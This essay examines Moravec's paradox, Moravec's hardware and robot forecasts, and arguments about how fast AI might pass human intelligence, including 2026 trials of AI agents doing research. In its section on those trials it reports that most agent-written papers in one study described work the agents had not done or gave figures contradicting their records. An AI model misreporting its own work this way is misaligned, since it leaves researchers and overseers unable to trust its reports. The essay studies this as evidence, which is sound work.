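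Mitchell also showed how the fallacy affected forecasts. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that a typical person can do with less than a second of thought. She thought he vastly underestimated how much goes on unconsciously in that second.

Unlike Narayanan, Mitchell accepted the paradox and used it to explain why forecasts fail. Her examples also show that lists of hard tasks can quickly become outdated. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and fluent chatbots arrived soon afterwards.

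*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) applies her question to people, as Moravec did with arithmetic. The champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and some animals navigate by echo, which people do badly.

The evolutionary explanation depends less on what interests researchers. A biologist can list an animal's abilities and estimate how old they are without knowing anything about AI. Erdil's proxy for selection, how much people differ at a skill, doesn't require a list of interesting problems either. This answers Narayanan's objection only for the biological half of the comparison. The AI half still depends on which abilities researchers have chosen to try to build into machines.

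### Closed and open domains

Narayanan calls the evolutionary explanation "highly dubious" and complains that AI researchers often make claims about the brain without training in biology. That's a reason to check the explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. His argument about reasoning is stronger.

Moravec's evidence that reasoning is easy for AI came from programs such as STRIPS, the planner for the robot Shakey. Narayanan replies that these programs worked only in closed domains, which, like chess, have fixed rules and clear criteria for success. He says they soon failed in open domains such as law or research. He makes the same point about IBM's Watson, which did extremely well in narrow demonstrations but not in real settings that differed from its training.

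Reasoning in an open domain requires common sense, which believers in the paradox usually put among the things that are easy for people and hard for machines. Narayanan therefore argues that, by the believers' own account, reasoning isn't easy for machines.

This is a good objection to the slogan that reasoning is easy, but Moravec's position is more careful. He put common sense on the bottom step of his scale, along with perception. He also called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because of the older sensorimotor knowledge beneath it. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that abstract thought isn't intrinsically difficult. If reasoning depends on that knowledge, a machine without it has solved only part of the problem.

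Narayanan also speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning to learn. If so, it would make little sense to ask how recently reasoning evolved, because most of its components would be very old. Language models make this harder to believe, since they reason passably about many subjects after learning mainly from text. But people with bodies wrote that text, so it may contain much of the common sense that a machine would otherwise lack.

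He also gives reasons for AI's limits that have nothing to do with biology. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, but nobody can give a program instant, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. In medicine, even a machine that reasons perfectly may be limited by existing medical knowledge.

### Research by AI agents in 2026

Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open domains was "still very much unsolved". Later that year he helped test this on AI research itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) used the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model's input data no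 longer resembles its training data.

For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. The papers' original authors then graded its work as conference reviewers would. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled all the engineering, including fixing rented computers that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' early ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the AI reviewer built into the system never accepted a draft.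 The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. But the sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI system's work. The team also disclosed that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

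Tests in other sciences have given similar results. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics for unpublished follow-ups to their own work, and for the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 of these follow-up problems. None of the 135 papers they produced met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

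The test behind these figures was strict, because a paper failed if it broke a single condition. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was imperfect. It was also one of the nine contestants and passed the integrity check most often, and Inc. Russia reported that human scientists agreed with it about scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and found no significant misreporting by Opus 4.8, but the model failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on every problem. Differences between the checks may explain these conflicting results as much as differences in the agents' behaviour.

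AI agents look better when people choose topics that a computer can check. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories supplied topics, computers and budgets, and 936 agents wrote and reviewed studies, mostly about small language models. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the scores from a blind comparison of 202 of these studies with human preprints. The agents' studies scored higher than the human papers for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00) but lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). Both judges were AI systems, so the large gap in rigour may partly reflect features that such systems tend to score highly.

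Agents also seem to be weak at choosing good questions on their own. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent formed its own questions and produced five finished papers. AI reviewers rated the papers roughly good enough for a workshop, but low in novelty.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, its agents completed 46% of research tasks of that length without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, so a different mix of tasks could explain part of the change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though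 one specialist said an agent had suggested important ideas. Anthropic judged in July that its model Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers.

Mathematics is the clearest exception to Narayanan's statement. OpenAI has announced new results on long-standing open problems, and Wang and colleagues wrote that recent breakthroughs make the latest systems comparable to highly skilled human researchers. Work on an open problem is open-ended because mathematicians don't know in advance how to solve it, but they can check a finished proof. Narayanan's point about feedback therefore fits this evidence better than his division between chess and research does.

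His statement is too strong if it covers all research, but it's accurate if it means that agents can't yet take over most research projects and return work that experts accept. Such projects are hard for people and, so far, for machines, so they belong in the part of the table that discussions of the paradox leave out.

### Alarm about reasoning, comfort about robots

Narayanan blames the paradox for two opposite mistakes. Some people think reasoning is a single skill that comes easily to computers, so when a program wins at chess, they conclude that AI will soon be superhuman at science, running companies or even governing. They then worry that leaders will have to hand decisions over to machines, or want to fund AI science at the expense of human scientists. Others think robotics is inherently hard, so they assume they needn't prepare for job losses or dangers from robots.

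His warning about robots is reasonable. Computer vision was a standard example of something machines couldn't do until deep learning brought a rapid advance around 2012, based mostly on scientific ideas from the 1980s. People then stopped citing vision as an "easy" task that defeats machines, so the paradox looked as sound as before. A breakthrough in robotics could have the same effect.

Some forecasts rest on the paradox as Narayanan describes, including Erdil's about AI research and Pinker's about gardeners and cooks. But Narayanan doesn't show that the paradox causes most people's alarm or complacency. Someone could expect rapid automation of research just because the tasks agents can complete get longer every few months.

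Narayanan would prefer that people stop relying on such forecasts and prepare for technology that already works. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, which left plenty of time to plan for the drivers who would lose work. One reader objected that such planning also requires a forecast, since many people were giving up on driverless cars until recently.

### How to test the paradox fairly

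The study needs a list of tasks that AI researchers didn't choose. O*NET, the database that Schaal used, would supply thousands of tasks from paid work, including many too mundane for a research paper. It leaves out most of what a one-year-old does, so the researchers would have to add skills from lists of developmental milestones and surveys of daily life. They would also need problems that experts have tried and failed to solve. After deciding how finely to divide the tasks, they could draw them at random from each source. About 200 independent tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as −0.2, but the study would need more because many tasks resemble one another.

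The researchers could measure human difficulty by training adults who are new to a task and recording how many hours the median person needs to reach a set standard. For skills that every adult already has, they would have to estimate hours of practice in childhood. They should record how long the task takes and how unpleasant it is in separate columns.

Biologists who haven't seen the results for machines would estimate each skill's evolutionary age from which related species share it. If fish, birds and mammals all have an ability, their common ancestor probably had it too. The estimates should be ranges, because similar abilities can evolve separately, as good eyes did in octopuses and people.

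A machine would succeed at a task when an independent team found that it matched the median trained adult on new examples at a stated cost. If no program can grade the work, experts could, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues, preferably without knowing who or what produced it. Tasks that no machine can do yet must stay in the data, marked as unsolved, because dropping them would bring back the selection that Narayanan objects to. Statisticians already handle this kind of data in medical trials, when some patients are still alive at the end.

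Effort is the hardest factor to control for, since machines may fail at a task only because nobody has tried to build one that can do it. Researchers could record how much money and data each task has received and compare tasks with similar amounts. Picking tasks at random from those nobody has tried to automate, and giving engineering teams the same budget for each, would be more convincing but more expensive.

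If Moravec's explanation is right, machines should take longer to master older skills even when effort and data are equal. If Narayanan is right, the negative correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines should largely disappear once the dull and hopeless tasks are included. The same study could support both, because a skill's age and its difficulty for people are measured separately.

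## Moravec's calculation that machine minds evolve ten million times faster

Moravec expected the paradox to be temporary. If robots saw badly because their computers were too weak, faster computers would close the gap between reasoning and sight. He therefore used the retina to estimate how much computing a brain does, and also estimated how quickly machines were catching up. He compared ancient animals with computer memories and concluded that machine minds were developing ten million times as fast as nervous systems had evolved.

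### What a retina is worth

The retina is a paper-thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is part of the brain, but biologists can study it far more easily than the rest. Besides light detectors, it contains circuits that detect edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image. The circuits do this about ten times a second for each region, which makes 10 million detections a second.

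Robot-vision programs do a similar job on camera images. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the cost at about 100 computer instructions for each detection:

10 million detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. In 2000 he reached nearly the same figure by weight, allowing about 50,000 MIPS per gram, or 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram human brain. He called this a "risky extrapolation".

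Most of the risk of error comes from scaling the retina figure up to the whole brain. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, or 1,000 times as many, so scaling by neurons instead of size gives 1 million MIPS for the brain. Around 1990 he had used a factor of 10,000, between the neuron and size ratios, and got 10 million MIPS from the same retina figure.

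The estimate also depends on how closely a program has to imitate the brain. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec accepted that this probably isn't enough to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what about a thousand neurons do together, without copying the individual cells.

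Moravec discussed the alternatives in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000). Simulating every neuron would take more computing, perhaps much more, but engineers could copy the brain's wiring without understanding it. A more abstract program might need much less computing but would be harder to invent. The computing power needed for human-level ability therefore depends on how much the programmers understand. Erdil's later estimate, based on how often synapses fire, ranges from Moravec's figure of 100 trillion operations a second to 100 times that.

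Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program of the time used about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue did the work of a computer with about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency.

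The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were equivalent to a billion MIPS, his efficiency would have been about one in 300, which sounds just as plausible. Later programs also played better than Deep Blue on ordinary personal computers, so the 3 million MIPS reflects Deep Blue's method rather than how much computing chess requires.

### Why robots stayed near one MIPS

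AI researchers' computers stayed at 1 MIPS until 1990, which on Moravec's scale is barely enough for an insect. Computers in general had become about 100,000 times more powerful since 1960. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, attributed the difference to researchers using cheaper and cheaper machines. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Whenever a dollar bought ten times as much computing, the researchers had about a tenth as much to spend on each machine.

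Around 1990, the price of the computers used for AI stopped falling, at a few thousand dollars or less, and their power began to rise. AI programs typically had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec's own robot program was running on 1,000 MIPS by 2000.

He matched these levels with what vision programs could do. A program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a patch of grey in a moving picture at 10, and a road at 100. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a rough three-dimensional sense of the surroundings, and 10,000 for finding objects in clutter. Programs could already find a part in a jumbled bin at 10 MIPS, but they took about an hour. At 10,000 MIPS, they would take about four seconds.

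This is good evidence that robots improved when their computers did, but programming methods changed too. Moravec noted that the best programs at 1 MIPS were carefully written by hand, while those at 100 MIPS had so many settings that learning programs adjusted them better than people could. Faster computers made learning practical, so his examples can't show how much of the improvement came from computing power alone and how much came from learning.

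Chess avoided the freeze because computer companies wanted the publicity and lent their best machines. In 1997, Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess, while the personal computers used for much AI research had a little over 100. This roughly 30,000-fold difference may explain some of the contrast between chess and sight in the 1990s. Computing power can't explain the original contrast, however, because the early block-finding robots failed on more powerful computers than the calculus programs had needed.

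### Matching neurons with bits

Moravec based the speed comparison on memory instead of instructions per second. He took the largest nervous systems at several dates since the Cambrian period, when animals first became diverse. For each one, he found the year when large computers commonly held about as many bits of memory as the nervous system had neurons. The last column of this table shows the years of evolution between one row and the next, divided by the corresponding years of computing.

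| Nervous system | Years ago | Computer memory | Year | Evolution compared with computing since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals, a few hundred neurons | 570 million | A few hundred bits | 1940 | |
| Earliest vertebrates, perhaps 100,000 | 470 million | 100,000 bits | 1955 | 6.7 million to 1 |
| Amphibians, a few million | 370 million | Millions of bits | 1965 | 10 million to 1 |
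| Small mammals, several hundred million | 220 million | 100 million bits | 1985 | 7.5 million to 1 |
| Early primates, up to several billion | About 65 million | Several billion bits | 1995 | 15.5 million to 1 |
| Apes, 20 billion | 30 million | Tens of billions of bits | 2000 | 7 million to 1 |
| Humans, 100 billion | 0 | 100 billion bits (expected) | About 2005 | 6 million to 1 |

Over the whole table:

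570 million years ÷ 65 years ≈ 8.8 million

Moravec rounded the figure to ten million times faster. He said large computers grew about as much each decade as large nervous systems had grown every hundred million years.

*Ripples and Puddles* derives the figure another way. The largest nervous systems grew from a fraction of a microgram half a billion years ago to several kilograms now, doubling in mass about every 15 million years. Computers doubled in power every two years after World War II and every year by the late 1990s, which was 7.5 million to 15 million times as fast. Ten million is a reasonable round number for how much faster computer power grew than nervous system mass.

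In the last row, going from apes with 20 billion neurons to humans with 100 billion took 30 million years, but the matching growth in computer memory was expected to take about five years. If ability kept pace with memory, a machine as clever as an ape in 2000 would have been as clever as a person by 2005.

Moravec's estimates of processing power give a similar interval. He rated a monkey at 5 million MIPS and a human at 100 million, and a computer that doubles in power every year would take a little over four years to make that 20-fold gain. However, the timetable he had published in 1991 allowed a decade between robots as smart as monkeys and robots that reason like people, so he didn't expect ability to follow as soon as the hardware allowed.

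### Memory is not ability

Measured by memory, a well-equipped personal computer in 2000 matched the apes. In the same article, Moravec compared his laboratory's latest robot with a guppy. The robot's computer had 1,000 MIPS and 500 megabytes of memory. That much memory, 4 billion bits, puts the robot among the table's early primates, which appeared hundreds of millions of years after the first fish.

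The article also compares robots with animals by behaviour, which gives a slower rate. Around 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built electronic "tortoises" that steered towards a light and recharged themselves, which Moravec likened to bacteria. He compared the computer-controlled robots of about 1970, including Shakey, with the first animals to have nervous systems, about 550 million years ago. He likened the Stanford Cart of 1980 to a slug and the robots of 2000 to guppies.

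If the guppy stands for the earliest fish, robots covered 80 million years of evolution in the 30 years after 1970. That is about 2.7 million times the original speed, less than a third of the rate based on memory. The comparisons between robots and animals also overstate the robots' abilities. Moravec's robot could build a three-dimensional map of a room, but a guppy finds food, escapes predators and reproduces.

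Moravec acknowledged that matching one bit with one neuron was arbitrary, and correctly said that a different match would leave the slope unchanged. Between 1940 and 2005 the memory in his table doubles about 28 times, or once every 2.3 years. If one neuron were matched with 1,000 bits, computers would need ten more doublings to equal each animal, so every computer date would be about 23 years later. The rate would still be 8.8 million to 1, but the date in the human row would move from 2005 to 2028.

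Moravec's own 1998 estimate of the brain's memory gives a reason to move the date even later. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. The 100 billion bits in the table are only 12,500 megabytes, so the brain would hold 8,000 times as much, and computers would need 13 more doublings to match it. That moves the date to 2018 if memory doubles every year and to about 2035 at the table's average pace. The ten-million-fold figure is the same in each case, so it can't be used to predict when machines will match people.

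Moravec's date for the memory was also too early. He expected 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) to be standard by about 2005, but an ordinary personal computer that year had around one gigabyte or less. Sixteen gigabytes, the nearest usual size, became common only around 2020. Large servers had that much memory in 2005, but none of them could hold an open-ended conversation. A computer with 16 gigabytes can now run a small language model that does so quite well, because people have since learned how to train one.

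### The largest brains

Moravec's table is supposed to follow the largest nervous systems, but it doesn't do so consistently. He wrote that when small mammals had several hundred million neurons, the enormous dinosaurs had several billion. By nervous system size, the dinosaurs belong in the table at about 220 million years ago. Replacing the early primates with them would leave the overall rate unchanged, because that depends only on the first and last rows. But the rate would be 5 million to 1 between amphibians and dinosaurs, then 38 million to 1 between dinosaurs and apes. The pace looks steady partly because Moravec switched to the lineage that led to humans.

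The table also ends with humans, but a list of the largest nervous systems should end with the sperm whale. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) wrote that elephants' brains are about five times the size of a human's, killer whales' brains are seven times the size, and sperm whales' brains are the largest of all.

In the 1970s Moravec was willing to accept this implication. He thought individual humans were perhaps not the most intelligent animals, and that humans owed their success to culture. McCarthy replied that modern man probably was the most intelligent. If McCarthy was right, brain size is a poor guide to ability, and the growth of the largest brains doesn't measure the growth of intelligence. Large brains were also not a goal of natural selection, which raises wider doubts about comparing its pace with that of engineers.

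### McCarthy's objection

The speed comparison matters for AI only if more computing brings more ability. McCarthy had questioned this in 1976, in reply to Moravec's *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). Moravec, whose slogan was "With enough power anything will fly," had argued that the shortage of computing power was distorting AI research. He estimated that human vision performs the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an entire million-point image. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of at least 1.6 million. Moravec thought the industry could close a gap of about that size within a decade.

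In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy answered that, with the ideas then current, even computers a billion times more powerful than existing ones might not reach human-level intelligence or vision. Moravec was asking for a millionfold increase. McCarthy thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if they were programmed well enough, but he conceded that the shortest path to AI might include the increase Moravec wanted.

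Moravec had also written that "brute force" solutions to most AI problems were already known, and that only the computing power to run them was missing. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a test. If Moravec had such a solution, he could have run it slowly on one picture and shown the result. On Moravec's figures, analysing a single picture completely would take a PDP-10 about 160,000 seconds (44 hours), and a newer model, the KL-10, about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time in his research.

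This is a strong objection, because a slow computer can do anything a fast one can if it has enough time and memory. Moravec's best answer was that researchers need computing power to find the method. His program for steering a robot took several minutes to process each image, and he often had to run it on tens of images to see whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, so one trial would have taken days or weeks, too long for a researcher to try many ideas.

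Computer vision later developed much as Moravec had hoped. Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, describes spending months at Oxford designing vision systems by hand. In early 2021 a simple system trained with far more computing overtook his approach. He sees this and the wider success of large models as support for Moravec. He also cites Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that can use more computing have repeatedly beaten those that rely on human knowledge of the problem.

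However, McCarthy was cautious about "current ideas", and the systems that succeeded use later ones. The ideas behind deep learning date mostly from the 1980s and existed for decades before they worked well, which supports Moravec. But running the programs of 1976 faster would not have made those ideas work. Modern systems also needed enormous collections of photographs and text, which neither man discussed.

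McCarthy's belief that existing computers might be enough has held up less well. In *What is artificial intelligence?* (2007), he still held that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Erdil's lowest estimate for the computation in a person's first 30 years is 10^23 operations, which would take about three billion years at one million operations a second. Nobody has found a way of learning efficient enough to run on a PDP-10, but one might exist, so this doesn't prove McCarthy wrong.

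*The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post replying to Albanie, accepts only half of Moravec's case. It agrees that AI needs enough computing power but argues that more won't overcome the limits of language models. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network that judges positions with a search through possible moves, so its success is partly due to its design, not only to computing power. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show which problems more computing power will fail to solve.

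### Five forecasts

Moravec's forecasts are easier to judge if his dates for computer hardware are considered separately from his dates for what machines would do with it.

| Year of forecast | Hardware | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Equal to a brain by about 1988, for about $1 million; at the price of a pocket calculator 15 years later | Machines that think as well as people begin to appear by about 1988 |
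| 1991 | Equal to a brain before 2041 | General-purpose robots in 2000–2010, robots that learn in 2010–2020, robots that rehearse tasks mentally in 2020–2030, robots that reason in 2030–2040 |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030 | Machines match human movement, hand-eye coordination and social skill by about 2048 |
| 1999 | Equal to a brain in 30 or 40 years | Robots with the mind of a lizard by 2010 and of a human by 2040 |
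| 2000 | Equal to a brain in two or three decades; 100 billion bits of memory standard by about 2005 | General-purpose robots perhaps by 2010 |

Moravec's 1978 forecast overestimated how quickly computing would become cheaper. He counted a $1,000 computer as roughly equal to one PDP-10 and thought a million of them would match a brain. He expected computing to become 1,000 times cheaper in ten years, which would bring the total cost down from $1 billion to $1 million. But according to his own later figures, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so $1 million bought about 1,000 MIPS, roughly a thousandth of the computing power he thought would match a brain.

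Moravec also kept raising his estimate of the computing power required. His earlier figure of a million PDP-10s comes to less than 1 million MIPS, but he raised the estimate to 10 million MIPS in 1991 and 100 million in 1998. He didn't push back the date when he expected the hardware to be available, because he came to believe that computers were doubling in power every year instead of every two years.

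The 1998 hardware forecast was much better. Graphics cards for home computers now perform around 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second and cost a few thousand dollars, more than Moravec's target of $1,000. The match isn't exact, because a card reaches that speed only when it performs the same operation on many numbers at once. Moravec also observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. By that ratio the cards would need 100 million megabytes, but they have only tens of thousands.

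Moravec's forecasts of robots' abilities have been less accurate than his forecasts of hardware. He expected that around 2010 there would be general-purpose robots the size of people, with 5,000 MIPS, that could do almost any simple chore for which someone had written a program. Personal computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but nobody was selling such a robot. In 1999 Moravec had said it would count against him if robots still lacked some animal skill after their computers had become powerful enough to match the animal's whole brain. By his own figures, computers in 2010 were powerful enough to match a lizard's brain, but robots still lacked a lizard's skills.

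Moravec could reply that he had underestimated the computing power of a lizard's brain, or that too few people were working on the problem. In 2000 only a few dozen small research groups were building robots that could navigate on their own, and his timetable depended on a large industry growing up to support this work. Both replies are plausible, but if any missed date can be explained by saying he underestimated the animal's brain, the claim that ability follows computing power becomes very hard to test.

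Commercial robots also had to meet a standard that animals don't. Moravec found that customers wanted at least six months between mistakes, and sent back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. He remarked that insects take lethal risks all the time. A robot as capable as an insect could therefore still be too unreliable for customers.

Moravec's most accurate prediction about robots was modest. In 2000 he expected the first mass-market household robot to be a small vacuum cleaner that would navigate the home, recharge itself and empty its own dust. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale within a few years. The early ones moved around without a map, and models that could do everything on his list followed in the 2010s.

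Moravec's forecasts for 2040 and later can't be judged yet, but machines haven't acquired skills in the order he expected. In *Ripples and Puddles* he predicted that perception would come first, with robots passing through stages like those of early vertebrates, mammals and primates before they learned to reason. He doubted that reasoning programs would acquire broad verbal common sense in the coming decades, because the subconscious processes beneath conscious thought are hard to observe and handle far more data. Language models aren't reasoning programs of the kind he had in mind, but they learned a good deal of verbal common sense from text, without a body, before anyone had built the robot with lizard-like intelligence that he forecast.

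## The argument that machines will cross the human range quickly

In Moravec's table, the step from apes to humans takes about five years of growth in computer memory. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a shorter distance, from the least intelligent person to the most intelligent. He thought people exaggerate this distance because they deal only with other people, and he suggested that a machine might cover it in about a month.

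### From the village idiot to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky compared two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On his own scale, a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the scale extends far to the right. He argued that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so they might differ only by a few minor genetic "engine tweaks". A chimp's brain differs much more in design from either of theirs.

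The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this drawing at a conference in 2006 and said Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky had reserved that end for minds such as a computer the size of Jupiter. He admitted that he got this idea from science fiction when he was twelve, and that fiction isn't evidence.

Evolutionary history gives roughly the same spacing. The ancestors of mice and chimps separated more than 70 million years ago, and those of chimps and humans six or seven million years ago. All living people belong to a species that is only a few hundred thousand years old.

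That essay gave no dates, but Yudkowsky (2008) added the timing in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagined an "AI arrow" creeping up the scale of intelligence past mice and chimpanzees, while people still called the machines dumb because they couldn't speak fluently or write science papers. The arrow would then cross "the tiny gap from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in a month or some similarly short period.

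The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted this passage in *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue that people who see everything below human level as equally stupid will miss the progress that machines make there and overestimate how hard machines are to improve. He made a weaker claim about timing, that building a machine as smart as the village idiot will almost certainly take longer than improving it until it is much smarter than anyone. AI research began in the 1950s, so a machine that reached the bottom of the human range in 2024 could take more than 60 years to pass the top without contradicting Bostrom's claim.

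Bostrom expected a much faster rise, but he argued for it separately, and it covered a wider range of intelligence. His "takeoff" starts at the level of a representative adult and ends with a machine vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. He thought a takeoff lasting decades or centuries was improbable.

### Width divided by speed

The argument becomes clearer as a formula:

crossing time = width of the human range ÷ rate of progress across it

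Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) has a made-up scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the village idiot 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that gains two points a year would take 70 years to get from 60 to 200. If Einstein belongs at 62, as Yudkowsky's drawing suggests, the same machine would take one year to get from the village idiot to Einstein. But if machines gain only a twentieth of a point a year, even that narrow range would take 40 years to cross.

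The evidence from brains and evolution concerns only the width. A shared cerebellum tells us nothing about how quickly engineers will make progress.

The formula's width and rate must also use the same unit. Yudkowsky measured width by differences in brain design, so the rate would have to be the speed at which engineers move through possible brain designs, which nobody has measured. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* avoids this confusion by separating performance from development effort, the difficulty of building a machine that performs at a given level. People with nearly the same brain design can perform very differently, and one neural network can take a thousand times as much computation to train as another with the same design.

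Even the width of the human range is doubtful if it is measured by anatomy. A commenter in the thread *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* told Yudkowsky that he had undersold his point, because mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. By that test, mice would also rank close to Einstein. Evolutionary time separates mice from chimps, but it puts chimps very close to people, even though people have been to the Moon and chimps have not. If six or seven million years of evolution can make that much difference to performance, the small genetic differences between people might also matter a great deal.

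Bostrom treated the rate as a separate problem. He divided the skilled effort going into a system, which he called optimization power, by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance. Putting his expression into the formula gives:

crossing time = width × recalcitrance ÷ optimization power

He had several reasons to think that recalcitrance might be low near human level, and none of them requires the human range to be narrow. A single missing insight might have been holding the machine back. Its owners could buy more computers once it had proved its worth. A machine that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, might master the Library of Congress within weeks. It might also take over the work of improving itself, which would raise the optimization power as well.

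Bostrom's library example is much weaker now. He described a machine that reaches human level before it has absorbed what people have written, but language models are trained on much of the internet first and became useful because of it. They can't get the same boost again when they reach human level.

### Broken rocket cars

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, rejected the inference that machines will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) asked readers to imagine a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. An inventor whose vehicle is slightly slower than the worst of them might conclude that it will soon be as fast as the best.

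The inventor would be wrong, because the slow cars may only be broken. Mending a fuel tank takes an afternoon, while designing a rocket car from scratch might take two centuries, and the slow car already contains nearly all of that design work. Similarly, the smartest people may just have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else. Grace's extreme case is a dead person, whose brain closely resembles a living one. Machines outperformed dead people long ago, but they did not quickly go on to outperform living people.

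She also explained why people would differ in intelligence however hard it was to improve the brain. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. In the simplest textbook model, each person starts life with an average of *U* new mutations, and each mutation reduces the number of children its carrier has by a fraction *s*. The total stops growing when selection removes mutations as fast as they appear:

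average number of harmful mutations per person = *U* ÷ *s*

If each person gains one new harmful mutation per generation and each mutation lowers fitness by 1%, people will carry an average of 100. By chance, most people will have between 80 and 120. If many of these mutations affect the brain, some people will think noticeably better than others. The formula doesn't include the difficulty of designing a better brain, so we can't infer that difficulty from the spread between people.

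According to this reply, the similarity of human brains doesn't tell us how long machines will take to cross the human range. That undermines Yudkowsky's argument but gives no reason to think they will cross it slowly. Grace thought the spread between people would be informative only if a typical mutation did about as much harm as a typical design improvement did good. She also thought that learning more about why people differ could support stronger conclusions. For example, evidence that human intelligence was rising quickly through new brain architecture would suggest that improvements are fairly easy to find.

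AI Impacts goes further and collects evidence that human performance varies widely. In laboratories that William Shockley studied in 1957, the most productive researchers often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. These people had all chosen their field, so the gap between them and everyone else is probably larger still.

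But these numbers don't measure ability directly. A researcher with ten times as many publications may have better equipment or more assistants, and a score of zero on the Putnam shows only that the questions were too hard to separate the weaker entrants. AI Impacts acknowledges that much of the difference could come from learning or from skills other than thinking.

### Alexander's explanations

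Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, but in 2017 he decided that the facts supported it less well than he had thought, because Grace's records showed programs taking decades to get from mediocre to world-class play at chess and other games. He considered her point about mutations but thought it left too much unexplained, since the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him far greater than the difference between that person and Einstein.

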